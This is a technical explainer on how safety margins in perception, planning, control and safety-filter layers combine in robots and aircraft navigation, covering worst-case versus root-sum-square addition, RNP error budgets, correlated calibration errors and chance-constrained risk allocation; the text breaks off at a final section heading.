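# How much caution to place at each layer of an autonomous system

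## What safety margins are and how they add up

A safety margin is extra distance, time or probability that engineers hold in reserve against error. Autonomous machines such as driverless cars, drones and warehouse robots have safety margins, as bridges and lifts do. In an autonomous machine, several pieces of software each include a margin. Different teams often write those pieces, and each team can choose its margin without knowing what the others chose. The machine hits something if the total is too small, and crawls, stops or refuses jobs it could have done safely if the total is too large.

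### Four layers and the errors they face

A delivery robot driving down a hospital corridor toward an open door uses three layers of software. The perception layer estimates where the robot and the door frame are from camera and laser readings. The planning layer picks a path through the opening. The control layer turns that path into wheel speeds and corrects the robot's drift. *Risk Bounded Nonlinear Robot Motion Planning With Integrated Perception & Control* (Renganathan, Safaoui and colleagues, 2022) divides a robot's software in the same way. Many robots also have a fourth layer, a safeguard that checks the output of the other three and can override it.

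Each layer can go wrong in its own way. Perception may place the door frame 10 cm too far left. The planner may use too simple a shape for the robot or rely on a wrong prediction of which way a pedestrian will turn. In the control layer, wheels slip and motors respond late, so the robot strays from its path (the farthest it can stray is the tracking error bound). The safeguard is meant to catch whatever the other layers miss, including software faults.

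Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety, that failures rarely stay in the layer where they start. For example, if perception misplaces a door frame, the planner may produce a crooked path, which the control layer then follows accurately. Renganathan and colleagues write that planners usually take perception's best estimate and ignore the uncertainty around it. They attribute this partly to the classical theory of linear systems, in which engineers can design estimation and control separately. They argue that this separation no longer holds once there are obstacles to avoid.

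### Safe sets and safety filters

A collision can become unavoidable before a robot touches anything. For example, a robot moving at 1 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 1 m/s every second, needs 0.5 m to stop. If it is 0.3 m from a wall and has no room to swerve, it will hit the wall whatever its software does.

The safe set is the set of states from which the system can avoid harm under the stated assumptions. A state here includes speed as well as position. For the braking robot, let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the braking rate. The safe set is then every state where

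d − v²/(2a) ≥ 0.

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the robot is outside the set. Such a set is useful because, under the right commands, a system that starts inside it never leaves. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review of the field, calls this property forward invariance.

A safety filter checks each proposed command and changes it only when needed to keep the system in the safe set. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on computer assistance for racing drivers, describes it as a supervisor that monitors continuously and steps in when necessary. The filter works the same way regardless of which software or person produced the command.

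Conservatism is caution beyond what safety requires in a given situation. A margin is conservative only when it makes the machine slow down, refuse a task or brake for a danger that its other margins already cover.

### Worst-case and probabilistic bounds

To size a margin, an engineer needs a bound on the error. A worst-case bound has the form "the door frame is never more than 0.15 m from the estimate", given certain assumptions. A probabilistic bound has the form "the estimate is within 0.15 m of the truth 95% of the time". The worst-case bound is simple to reason with, but somebody has to justify the word "never". Sensor errors seldom have a hard limit, so a worst-case bound that can be justified tends to be large.

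The probabilistic number is smaller and depends on the shape of the error distribution. A Gaussian (bell-curve) error stays within about two standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. If the engineer knows only the mean and standard deviation, Chebyshev's inequality gives the same 95% at about 4.5 standard deviations, which more than doubles the margin. Renganathan and colleagues warn that assuming a Gaussian without justification can lead to badly miscalculated risk. Their planner limits the collision risk at each time step under the worst distribution that fits the known mean and spread. A 95% figure is useful only if the estimate behind it is calibrated, meaning that its stated 95% range contains the true value 95% of the time.

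### Three margins and one doorway

The delivery robot is 0.6 m wide and the door is 1.2 m wide. Driving through the middle, the robot has 0.30 m of clearance on each side. Suppose the perception team reserves 0.15 m for error in the position of the door frame, and the control team reserves 0.12 m for straying from the path. The engineer who writes the safety filter adds 0.10 m for the delay between a corrective command and the wheels' response. The planner adds nothing and simply looks for a path with enough room. Each margin fits into 0.30 m on its own. Together they come to

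0.15 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.37 m,

and the robot stops in front of a door that a porter with a trolley of the same width would walk straight through. By this rule it needs a door 1.34 m wide.

The plain sum is the right one if all three errors can reach their limits at the same moment and toward the same doorpost. That is rare when the errors have nothing to do with each other. Assume that they are independent, Gaussian and centred on zero, and that each margin is a 95% bound. The variances of independent errors add, so the combined 95% bound is the root of the summed squares:

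√(0.15² + 0.12² + 0.10²) = √0.0469 ≈ 0.22 m.

Now the robot passes with 0.08 m to spare. Under the same assumptions, the combined error exceeds the full 0.30 m in about 0.7% of passes and 0.37 m in about 0.08%. By adding up three 95% margins, the engineers ruled out the doorway because they were requiring a margin that covers more than 99.9% of passes, a figure none of them had chosen.

By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances, however the failures are related. If each of the three errors exceeds its margin in 5% of passes, at least one of them does so in at most 15%. The 0.37 m margin is therefore enough in at least 85% of passes however the errors are related, and in over 99.9% if they are independent and Gaussian. The second figure does not apply to errors with a common cause, which are a persistent problem in aircraft navigation.

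Conservatism allocation means deciding how much of the 0.30 m each layer keeps. The term comes from a February 2026 robotics paper, *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* by Kim, Chen and colleagues, but the practice is older. *Synthesis of separable controlled invariant sets for modular local control design* (2015) described a trade-off between conservatism, modularity and computing effort. Engineers who design each subsystem's controller separately can later replace one without redoing the rest, but this requires some extra caution in the design.

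Factories add margins the worst-case way because a written specification tells them to. ISO/TS 15066 covers robots that share a workspace with people, and it sets the shortest permitted distance between a moving robot part and a person as a plain sum. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) lists the terms:

- the distance a person walks while the robot reacts and stops
- the distance the robot travels before it starts to brake
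- the robot's stopping distance
- an allowance for how far a person can reach into the zone before the sensor responds
- the sensor's error about the person's position
- the error in the robot's own position

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates the safety margin for a fast robot arm. The arm moves at up to 5 m/s, reacts in 4 milliseconds and takes another 100 milliseconds to stop, while the person walks at 1.6 m/s. The total is 0.236 m before adding the intrusion allowance and the sensor's error in locating the person. The person's walking accounts for about 0.17 m of that total.

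Root-sum-square would be the wrong way to combine most of the terms in this sum. The robot covers its stopping distance every time it brakes, whereas an error could be positive or negative. The rule could apply only to the two position errors, and only if they are independent. Engineers do reduce the remaining terms in other ways. For example, *Safe physical HRI* uses the robot's average speed during braking where the specification calls for the maximum.

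### Measuring conservatism

Researchers measure conservatism by the performance it takes away, because it has no unit of its own. The simplest measures are task time and completion rate. In *Continuous-Time Safe Planning and Control for Agile Quadrupeds*, MacLin, Peterson and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated four-legged robot across 50 fields, each 20 m long with 25 fixed cylinders as obstacles, and allowed 40 seconds per field. They compared their planner with a multistage safety filter from earlier work and with a version of their planner that limited the robot's speed in every direction to its maximum sideways speed.

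| Method | Goals reached, fixed obstacles | Collisions, fixed obstacles | Time to goal, fixed obstacles | Collisions, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New planner | 50 of 50 | 0 | 9.7 s | 9 of 50 |
| New planner, speed capped | 50 of 50 | 0 | 16.5 s | 10 of 50 |
| Earlier safety filter | 39 of 50 | 0 | 24.8 s | 27 of 50 |

With the filter, the robot never hit a fixed obstacle, but in 11 runs it never arrived. Eight of those runs were still stuck after the researchers doubled the time limit. Among moving obstacles, the robot collided in more than half the runs, so the caution that stopped it in the first test did not prevent collisions in the second. The new planner's designers ran this comparison in simulation, and part of the gap may come from the filter's simpler model of the robot's motion. The effect of the speed cap is easier to isolate because only the model of the robot's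 motion changed. The cap added about 70% to the time among fixed obstacles, with no visible gain in safety. Among moving obstacles, the capped planner cleared four fields in which the uncapped one collided, but its total was no better.

Intervention rate is a third measure. A monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026), defines it as human interventions per scheduled operating hour and recommends that operators record the reason for each one. Without the reasons, the count mixes interventions that prevented harm with nuisance interventions, which were not needed to prevent it.

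*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) examines how the size of a protective zone affects how often a factory robot stops. In two working cells, a camera recorded where people stood and walked over several shifts. The researchers then replayed those tracks against zones of different sizes and counted the stops each zone would have caused, separately for people working at the cell and people walking past. A large zone lets the robot move fast, but passers-by keep stopping it. A small zone causes fewer of these stops but forces the robot to move more slowly or brake harder. In one cell the recommended distance fell from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, which still met the specification, and productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average. The study covered only two cells, and confidentiality agreements prevented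 the researchers from publishing the full data, so the 9% is a rough indication of scale.

Engineers can measure the size of the permitted region before the machine moves. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) compares methods for computing this region. One of them, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, finds the largest set of states in which a controller can keep the system within its constraints, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Methods that need less computation may return a smaller set, which leaves the machine less room to operate. On real hardware, researchers can measure how much room remains during a run. *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control* (2025) tracks how close a robot arm's joints come to a forbidden region and reports the smallest distance in each run. A value below zero would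 be a violation, and a larger value means a more conservative controller.

### Layers with no margin of their own

Zero margin in one layer can be correct if another layer covers the error. The camera in the factory study needs no margin because it only supports a recommendation, which a safety engineer reviews, and a separate laser scanner still stops the robot as before. Even if a camera error spoils the recommendation, it cannot bring the robot closer to anyone than the approved zone allows. Bajrami and colleagues report that the companies would not have allowed the camera into a working cell on any other terms.

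MacLin and colleagues deliberately allow error where another layer can correct it. Their planned paths satisfy the robot's equations of motion only approximately, because the mismatch becomes tracking error, which the walking controller can correct. The limits on speed and on clearance from obstacles hold along the entire planned path, since violating one could cause a collision. The planner also keeps a small clearance margin for the tracking error that builds up between one plan and the next. It treats the robot as a circle, which implicitly adds a further margin of about 0.05 m lengthwise and 0.35 m sideways. The sideways margin alone is more than the delivery robot's whole clearance at the door.

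Safety margins can also leave some errors uncovered. MacLin and colleagues had a real four-legged robot cross a field of five moving robots 22 times, and two of the crossings ended in contact. The researchers think the likely cause is that the planner treats every obstacle as stationary until the next update. The guarantee did not cover obstacle movement between updates, perception error, or tracking error beyond the clearance margin.

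It is worse when a team assumes that another layer provides protection and nobody has checked that it does. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) warns of guarantees at one level being "silently violated at another". Teams can easily make this mistake with safety filters, which look like a last line of defense that will catch anything. According to *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026), a filter needs fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds, and those come from perception. The Shanghai monograph calls for checks based on evidence sufficiently independent of the component being checked.

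Suppose the perception team drops its 0.15 m margin at the doorway because it expects the safety filter to catch any mistake. That may be sound if the filter has its own distance sensor. But if the filter gets the door's position from the same camera estimate, both layers share any error in it. If the door frame is 0.15 m closer than estimated, the filter computes 0.30 m of clearance where there is only 0.15 m, and lets the command through. The remaining margins allow 0.12 m for straying and 0.10 m for delay. If the robot uses both in full, it overlaps the doorpost by 0.07 m, even though every component is within its stated limits.

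## Aircraft navigation: one error allowance for sensing and steering

An aircraft approaching a runway in cloud is subject to the same two errors as the delivery robot. Its computer's estimate of its position may be wrong, and it may not follow its planned path exactly. Civil aviation sets one limit for the two errors combined, so a more accurate autopilot can make up for a less accurate position estimate.

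This approach is called performance-based navigation. Earlier rules listed the equipment an aircraft had to carry, in some cases down to the model. Such rules delayed new equipment and made certification more expensive, according to the *Performance-based Navigation (PBN) Manual* (2013) from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport. The newer rules state how accurately an aircraft must navigate, and operators choose among the permitted sensors.

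### Three errors under one limit

ICAO divides an aircraft's sideways error into three parts:

- path definition error: the gap between the path the procedure's designer intended and the path in the aircraft's computer
- navigation system error: the gap between the aircraft's true position and its estimated position, which is the sensing error
- flight technical error: the gap between the estimated position and the path in the computer, which is the steering error

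Together they make up the total system error, the distance between where the aircraft is and where the path's designer wanted it. In its *Approval Guidance for RNP Operations and Barometric Vertical Navigation* (2016), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats path definition error as zero because aircraft load their paths from a checked database. The remaining errors come from sensing and steering.

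The limit is written as the letters RNP, for required navigation performance, followed by a number of nautical miles (NM). At RNP 0.3, the total error must stay within 0.3 NM, about 560 m, to either side for at least 95% of the flight time. Airliners on a standard RNP approach fly the final segment at RNP 0.3 and the earlier segments at RNP 1. Over oceans, the limit can be 4 or 10 NM. RNP 0.3 is also the name of a navigation specification that covers most phases of flight. ICAO's *Performance-based Navigation (PBN) Manual* (2023) restricts that specification to helicopters.

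The aircraft must also alert the crew if the probability of a total error greater than twice the RNP number (0.6 NM here) rises above 1 in 100,000. Older specifications, labelled RNAV (area navigation), set the 95% limit but do not require this alert.

### What a tighter autopilot buys

ICAO assumes that the component errors are independent, Gaussian and centred on zero, so they combine by root-sum-square. Suppose an aircraft's steering error stays within 0.25 NM for 95% of the time. At RNP 0.3, the allowance left for sensing is

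√(0.30² − 0.25²) ≈ 0.17 NM.

If a better autopilot halves the steering error to 0.125 NM, the allowance becomes

√(0.30² − 0.125²) ≈ 0.27 NM.

The aircraft can now meet the 95% limit with position errors about 60% larger. Position accuracy varies during a flight with the spread of satellites across the sky, or with the aircraft's distance and angle to ground beacons. An aircraft that steers well can therefore continue in conditions where one that steers badly would lose its approval for the procedure. If the regulators had required the two errors to be simply added together, the sensing allowance would have been only 0.05 NM with the first autopilot and 0.175 NM with the second.

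The requirement on rare errors is usually stricter than the 95% limit. ICAO calculates that, if the total error is Gaussian, a system that just meets the 1-in-100,000 requirement has to keep its 95% error to about 0.26 NM, not 0.30 NM. This reduces the sensing allowance to a little under 0.09 NM for the first autopilot and about 0.23 NM for the second. Halving the steering error now multiplies the allowance by more than two and a half.

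ICAO also accepts a simpler check for satellite navigation that adds the errors as a worst case. The receiver calculates how far wrong its position could be if it had an undetected fault, and that figure must stay below twice the RNP number minus the 95% steering error. At RNP 0.3, the limit is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 NM with the first autopilot and 0.475 NM with the second. The manual therefore combines ordinary errors by root-sum-square but subtracts the steering error directly when allowing for a hidden fault. This seems reasonable because a faulty receiver can keep the position estimate off to one side for as long as the fault lasts, and ordinary steering errors may then fall on the same side.

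Further improvements in steering add much less to the sensing allowance. Cramer and Rodriguez (2013), in *Analysis of Aircraft Lateral Path Tracking Accuracy*, measured the steering error of Boeing 737s in airline service with the autopilot on. The standard deviation was between 50 and 160 feet, depending on the phase of flight. Even at 160 feet, a Gaussian error would stay within about 0.05 NM 95% of the time, which leaves nearly 0.30 NM for sensing. Reducing the steering error from 0.125 NM to 0.05 NM adds only about 0.02 NM to the sensing allowance, because the smaller error contributes little to a root-sum-square total. After that, an engineer who wants more margin has to improve the position estimate.

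The same recordings cast some doubt on the Gaussian assumption. The largest deviations were about 3,600 feet, more than 20 standard deviations, which a Gaussian error would practically never produce. They almost reach the 0.6 NM limit (3,646 feet), although the flights were ordinary departures and arrivals, not specifically approaches at RNP 0.3. Some of the deviations may be recording faults, because Cramer and Rodriguez found sudden jumps that they could not explain and left them in the data. The results were also initial and came from a single operator.

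Cramer (2009) had defended the assumption earlier, in *On-Board Performance Monitoring and Alerting (OPMA)*. Members of an ICAO panel had worried that a Gaussian model would understate the risk of collision if large errors were more common than it predicts. Cramer replied that manufacturers had run many millions of simulated flights that supported the model. He added that the model holds for flight on autopilot, whereas historical data show that errors in manual flight tend not to be Gaussian. The manufacturers' data were proprietary, so the panel could not check them. The long tails in the 737 recordings, if real, support the panel members' concern.

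### Alerts and who watches the steering

When the navigation system can no longer guarantee the required performance, it alerts the crew, who must then stop relying on it for that procedure. ICAO treats the loss of the system as a minor failure only if the crew can switch to another means of navigation and reach a suitable airport. On final approach, a crew that cannot see the runway abandons the landing and climbs along the missed approach path, where the standard RNP number goes back up to 1.

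According to ICAO, an alert probably means that the system can no longer check its position data, for instance because it receives too few satellites, and the aircraft's most likely location is still exactly where the display shows it. Because the system must guarantee its position, it raises most alerts while the aircraft is on course, and the crew may abandon an approach that would have gone well. DO-236B, the industry standard that Cramer quotes, therefore requires that an aircraft lose its RNP capability through an alert less than once in 10,000 flight hours. Without this limit, a manufacturer could meet the safety requirement with a system that raised an alert at the slightest doubt.

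The opposite case is more dangerous. Some systems assume a fixed distribution for steering error instead of measuring it during flight. ICAO warns that if the aircraft then drifts far from its path, the system gives no alert, even when the total error is many times the RNP number. Cramer notes that the position uncertainty shown to pilots also leaves out steering error. The crew therefore has to catch steering error by watching the deviation display. The FAA expects pilots to stay within half the RNP number of the path, which is 0.15 NM at RNP 0.3, but allows brief deviations of up to the full number around turns.

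An aircraft that monitors the total error can use its sensing allowance more fully. If position and steering have separate monitors, the satellite alert must come at the RNP number, 0.30 NM, but if one system monitors the total error, regulators may let the alert wait until twice that, 0.60 NM. The separate position monitor has to be stricter because it cannot account for how well the aircraft is steering at that moment.

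When an aircraft gives no alert, the caution has to come from outside it. The RNAV 5 specification requires aircraft to stay within 5 NM of their path for 95% of the flight time, but does not require an alert for excessive errors. In ICAO's examples of spacing between such routes, one country needed 30 NM in heavy traffic without radar or other surveillance. A region with radar used 16.5 NM for traffic in the same direction and 18 NM for opposite directions. Authorities have gone down to 10 NM where controllers could step in quickly enough. Relying on controllers therefore reduced the spacing by up to 20 NM, but added to their workload.

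All these limits cover equipment and exclude human mistakes such as selecting the wrong route. ICAO calls these blunders a major source of navigation error and expects them to become the largest source of risk as satellite navigation improves. A better autopilot does not prevent them, because it follows whatever route was selected, even if that route is wrong.

### When the errors share a cause

The 0.17 NM and 0.27 NM allowances also depend on sensing and steering errors being independent, but a single event can affect both. Suppose an aircraft is exactly on its path when its estimated position jumps 0.1 NM to the right. The total error is still zero because the sensing error and the apparent steering error cancel. The autopilot then turns left to correct a deviation that does not exist. A few moments later, the apparent steering error is back to zero, but the aircraft is 0.1 NM left of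 its path.

Engineers describe such a link with a correlation, ρ, which runs from −1 (the errors always offset each other) through 0 (no linear link) to +1 (they always rise and fall together). In *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose*, Baral (2026) examined what happens when engineers combine two calibrated estimates without knowing ρ. In the example, a ground robot must predict where a moving obstacle will be in 3 seconds. One software module estimates the obstacle's position, with a standard deviation σₚ of 0.30 m, and another estimates its velocity, with a standard deviation σᵥ of 0.20 m/s. Each estimate is well calibrated on its own.

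The predicted position is the current position plus the velocity times the horizon H. Over 3 seconds, the velocity error grows to 0.60 m. The variance of the prediction is

σ² = σₚ² + H²σᵥ² + 2Hρσₚσᵥ = 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.36ρ.

An engineer who assumes independence drops the last term. The standard deviation is then 0.67 m and the 95% range is ±1.31 m, whatever the real correlation. In Baral's simulation, that fixed range contained the obstacle's true position in anything from 86% to almost 100% of cases:

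| Correlation ρ | True variance | True standard deviation | True 95% range | Coverage of the ±1.31 m range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.126 m² | 0.35 m | ±0.70 m | 99.98% |
| 0 | 0.450 m² | 0.67 m | ±1.31 m | 94.99% |
| +0.9 | 0.774 m² | 0.88 m | ±1.72 m | 86.46% |

If the position and velocity errors are positively correlated, an obstacle that seems farther ahead than it is also seems faster than it is, and the two errors add up. This can easily happen if the velocity module works from successive position estimates, since an error in the latest position then also affects the velocity estimate. If the correlation is negative, the errors partly cancel.

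Testing the two modules more thoroughly on their own would not help. Baral proves that no rule using only the modules' separate uncertainties can give the correct answer for two different correlations. The inputs are the same in both cases, so the rule must give the same answer, but the correct answers differ. A Kalman filter, a common algorithm for estimating position and velocity together, keeps track of the correlation. The problem arises when separate teams develop the modules and each passes on only its own module's uncertainty.

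The formula also applies to the aircraft. The first autopilot has a steering error of 0.25 NM and a sensing error of 0.17 NM. If the correlation between the two errors were +0.5, the 95% total would be 0.36 NM, and the aircraft would be more than 0.30 NM off its path about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

### Calibration can remove useful caution

Baral then used the predictions in a simulated crossing. The robot drives 6 m at 1 m/s while an obstacle crosses its path. Every 0.2 seconds it estimates the risk of collision, drives on if the risk is below 5%, and otherwise stops. Baral compared four ways of combining the errors. The first assumes the errors are independent. The second measures the joint errors of the two modules on 1,000 samples. The third assumes the worst case, in which the standard deviations add up to 0.90 m. The fourth uses the true correlation, which a real robot would not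 know, and serves as a benchmark. Each method ran through 30,000 trials per correlation, with the same obstacles and errors. The table gives collisions per 10,000 trials and the average number of 0.2-second steps the robot spent stopped.

| Correlation ρ | Independence assumed | Measured | Worst case | True correlation known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 1.7 collisions, 10.89 steps | 160.3 collisions, 6.74 steps | 0.0 collisions, 14.33 steps | 164.0 collisions, 6.74 steps |
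| 0 | 25.7 collisions, 12.02 steps | 21.7 collisions, 12.21 steps | 2.3 collisions, 15.00 steps | 25.7 collisions, 12.02 steps |
| +0.9 | 39.7 collisions, 12.40 steps | 7.7 collisions, 15.38 steps | 7.3 collisions, 15.16 steps | 8.7 collisions, 14.92 steps |

At ρ = +0.9, the independence assumption made the error range too narrow. The robot collided about five times as often as with the measured correlation and waited 0.6 seconds less per crossing. The worst-case combination did about as well as the measured one because the errors were close to the worst case. At ρ = −0.9, the worst-case combination made the range wider than necessary. Its 95% range contained the true position every time, and the robot stood still for more than twice as long as with the measured correlation.

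The measured correlation also gave correct 95% ranges at ρ = −0.9, with a coverage of 95.18%. But the robot collided in about 160 of every 10,000 trials, compared with 1.7 when it wrongly assumed independence. The wrong assumption almost doubled the estimated standard deviation, so the robot often estimated a risk above 5% when the real risk was lower, and waited. Baral attributes the low collision rate to this excess caution. Calibration removed the excess caution, so the robot drove on whenever the real risk was just under 5%, as its rule allowed.

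Nobody had chosen that extra caution, but it was preventing most of the collisions. An engineer who corrects the uncertainty estimate therefore has to recheck the risk threshold, which may have seemed safe only because the estimate was too pessimistic. In a separate set of runs at ρ = −0.9, Baral tightened the threshold from 5% to 1%. The robot given the true correlation stood still for 8.52 steps, compared with 10.81 for the robot that assumed independence at 5%. Baral gives no collision counts for those runs, so it is unclear whether the stricter threshold restored the lost safety. At ρ = +0.9, the same change cut collisions for the robot given the true correlation from 11.7 to 1.7 per 10,000.

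The same 5% threshold also led to very different collision rates over a whole crossing. With the exact correlation known, the rate was 164 per 10,000 at ρ = −0.9 and 8.7 per 10,000 at ρ = +0.9. Both robots were correctly calibrated, but the second had less precise predictions and stood still for more than twice as long. The threshold limits the estimated risk of each decision, and a crossing contains dozens of decisions, so an engineer who wants a certain collision rate per crossing has to test for that rate directly.

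Measuring the correlation took little data in this example. With 250 joint samples, the coverage came within two percentage points of 95% in over 92% of repeated attempts, and with 1,000 it did so in nearly all of them. Without joint data, a team could still state a limit on the correlation, but somebody would have to justify it. If the correlation between the modules' errors always stays between -0.3 and 0.3, the 95% range needs to be at most ±1.46 m, compared with ±1.76 m for the full worst case.

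The collision figures come from Baral's simulation of two Gaussian modules, with a fixed correlation and a robot that can only drive or stop. Correlations of ±0.9 are extreme, and Baral does not measure how strongly errors correlate in any real robot. The variance formula and the proof do not depend on the simulation. Baral expects the link between errors in a real system to change with the situation and to take forms that a single correlation cannot describe. Baral suggests recording the errors of all modules at the same moments, calibrating the final risk estimate on those records, and rechecking it when conditions change, but does not test this procedure.

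## A race car and an underwater vehicle: spending a limited risk of failure along a route

Baral's simulated robot limited the risk of each decision, but its collision rate over a whole crossing varied widely from one setting to the next. A planner can instead limit the risk of the whole trip and work out how much of that risk each part of the route may use. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, explain the idea with a race car. The driver wants to finish as fast as possible while keeping the probability of hitting a wall during the race below, say, 0.1%. Driving close to the wall shortens the path in a corner but saves no time on a straight, so a good driver leaves a narrow margin in the corners and a wide one everywhere else.

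Ono and Williams built the method for an autonomous underwater vehicle that maps the seafloor for up to 20 hours without supervision. The vehicle gets sharper data when it travels close to the bottom, but tides and currents can push it into the seafloor. Their planner needs only a limit on the probability of a crash. A common alternative is to have the planner maximise the expected total of a reward for data and a penalty for a crash, but Ono and Williams object that nobody can say what a scientific discovery is worth compared with a lost vehicle.

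### From one limit to a margin at every step

A requirement that must hold with at least a stated probability is a chance constraint. Let xᵢ be the vehicle's position at step i and Rᵢ the safe region at that step, here the water above the seafloor. For a trip of T steps, the chance constraint is

Pr(x₁ ∉ R₁ or x₂ ∉ R₂ or … or x_T ∉ R_T) ≤ Δ.

This probability is hard to compute because it involves the positions at all steps together. The union bound replaces it with a separate condition for each step:

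Pr(xᵢ ∉ Rᵢ) ≤ δᵢ for every i, with δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T ≤ Δ.

Any plan that meets these conditions also meets the original one. Δ is now a risk budget, and each δᵢ is one step's share.

Each share then becomes a distance. Suppose the vehicle's position error toward the obstacle is Gaussian with standard deviation σᵢ. If the planned position is a distance m from the boundary, the vehicle crosses the boundary with probability 1 − Φ(m/σᵢ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Setting this equal to δᵢ gives the margin:

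mᵢ = σᵢ · Φ⁻¹(1 − δᵢ).

The planner moves each boundary inward by mᵢ and finds the best path inside the new boundaries. This problem contains no probabilities, so an ordinary path planner can solve it.

Take a route of ten steps with two tight bends and a total risk of 1%:

| Steps | Equal shares | Margin | Unequal shares | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bends | 0.10% each | 3.09σ | 0.46% each | 2.60σ |
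| 8 other steps | 0.10% each | 3.09σ | 0.01% each | 3.72σ |

Both columns of shares add up to 1%. If σ is 0.5 m, the unequal shares let the car pass about 0.24 m closer to the wall in the bends but require it to stay about 0.31 m farther away elsewhere, where it has room. The trade works because Gaussian tails thin out quickly, so cutting the risk at a step to a tenth adds only 20% to the margin there. Putting the whole 1% on the two bends would shrink the margin there by only another 0.03σ, and the other eight steps would need an infinite margin.

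### The iterative risk allocation algorithm

Finding the best shares is difficult because a planner can get stuck on an allocation that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Ono and Williams improve the shares step by step:

1. Give every step an equal share, Δ/T.
2. Compute the margins and find the best path for them.
3. Find the steps where the path stays clear of the margin. The real risk there is lower than the share, so reduce the share part of the way: new share = α × old share + (1 − α) × real risk, with α between 0 and 1.
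4. Add up the risk that this frees and divide it equally among the steps where the path touches the margin.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the cost hardly improves any more.

In the ten-step example, suppose the first path runs 4σ from the wall at each of the eight easy steps, so the real risk at each is about 0.003%. With α = 0.3, the risk allotted to each easy step falls from 0.1% to about 0.032%, which frees 0.54% in total. Each of the two bends receives half of that, so after one round its allotted risk rises to 0.37% and its margin falls from 3.09σ to 2.68σ.

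The cost never rises from one round to the next because the previous path always remains available. Step 3 widens margins only where the path has room to spare, and since α is greater than zero, the wider margin still stops short of the path. At the easy steps above, it grows to 3.41σ, which is less than 4σ. Step 4 only narrows margins. The algorithm settles once the path touches the margin at every step, but Ono and Williams do not guarantee that the result is the best possible plan. In their simulations, a larger α made the algorithm settle sooner on a worse plan.

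### Results for the underwater vehicle

Ono and Williams tested the algorithm in simulation with a model of a real underwater vehicle and real depth data from Monterey Bay. The vehicle moved forward at 3 knots, and the planner chose its depth at 20 steps, 5 seconds apart. The planner had to keep the average planned height above the seafloor as low as possible, with a collision risk of at most 5%.

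They compared it with two earlier methods. Ellipsoidal relaxation finds an ellipsoid that has the required probability of containing the errors of all steps at once, and keeps the whole ellipsoid away from the seafloor. Particle control draws random disturbances, 20 in this test, and searches for a plan that fails under no more than the permitted fraction of them. Ono and Williams then measured how often each plan failed in 100,000 simulated runs.

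| Method | Cost (average planned height) | Collision risk (limit 5%) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | 99.3 | below 0.001% | 1.9 s |
| Iterative risk allocation | 55.2 | 3.7% | 4.1 s |
| Particle control | 51.1 | 8.5% | 481.2 s |

Ellipsoidal relaxation used almost none of the permitted risk, and its cost was 80% higher than that of iterative risk allocation. Particle control reached a cost of 51.1 by exceeding the risk limit, and it took eight minutes to plan 100 seconds of travel. Ono and Williams argue that the best plan within the limit must have a cost above 51.1, which would put their own plan within 10% of the optimum.

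The table does not show how much of the gain came from moving risk between steps. Ellipsoidal relaxation spreads risk evenly, but it also uses a much looser bound than the union bound. A run with the union bound and an equal share of risk at each step would have separated the two effects.

### Optimising the controller together with the risk shares

Ono and Williams change only the second factor of the margin σᵢ · Φ⁻¹(1 − δᵢ). The first factor, σᵢ, depends partly on the control layer. A feedback controller that corrects sideways drift firmly reduces the sideways σ, but not to zero, because it also reacts to sensor noise.

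Vitus and Tomlin, in *On Feedback Design and Risk Allocation in Chance Constrained Control* (2011), optimise both factors. Optimising them at the same time is hard because the formula multiplies one by the other. Fixing either one makes the problem convex, so any local optimum is also global and standard software can find it. Vitus and Tomlin therefore alternate between fixing the risk shares to compute the best controller and path, and fixing the controller to compute the best shares.

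The test used a simulated robot moving among obstacles on a two-dimensional plane, with a risk limit of 15%. The objective was to minimize a combination of the robot's final distance from its goal and its control effort.

| Controller | Risk bound and shares | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, fixed | not optimised | 0.184 |
| Optimised | ellipsoidal relaxation | 0.186 |
| Optimised | union bound, equal shares | 0.146 |
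| Optimised | union bound, equal shares scaled up | 0.120 |
| Optimised | union bound, optimised shares | 0.116 |

With the standard controller, the robot had to take a detour because its vertical uncertainty was too large for the shorter route. Ellipsoidal relaxation also forced the detour, although the real risk of its plan was only 0.4%. Optimising the shares lowered the cost from 0.146 to 0.116, a 21% reduction. Vitus and Tomlin call this a 26% improvement, measured relative to the final cost.

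They also tried keeping the shares equal and raising them all together until the real risks added up to 15%. That alone lowered the cost to 0.120. In this example, most of the gain seems to have come from using risk that the original equal shares left unused, and little from deciding which step should get it.

This method moves caution from planning to control. The planner can leave a narrower margin because the controller holds the robot closer to its path, but the motors have to work harder. The example may understate this extra effort, since it limits only the average commands. A large correction can then exceed what a real motor delivers, and the robot would drift farther than the plan assumes. Vitus and Tomlin note that engineers could put a chance constraint on the commands too.

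Covariance steering also requires the controller to bring the spread of possible final states down to a prescribed size, as a spacecraft needs before docking. Engineers can optimise the risk shares in the same way, by alternating between optimising the shares and optimising the controller.

### The extra margin that sampled constraints need

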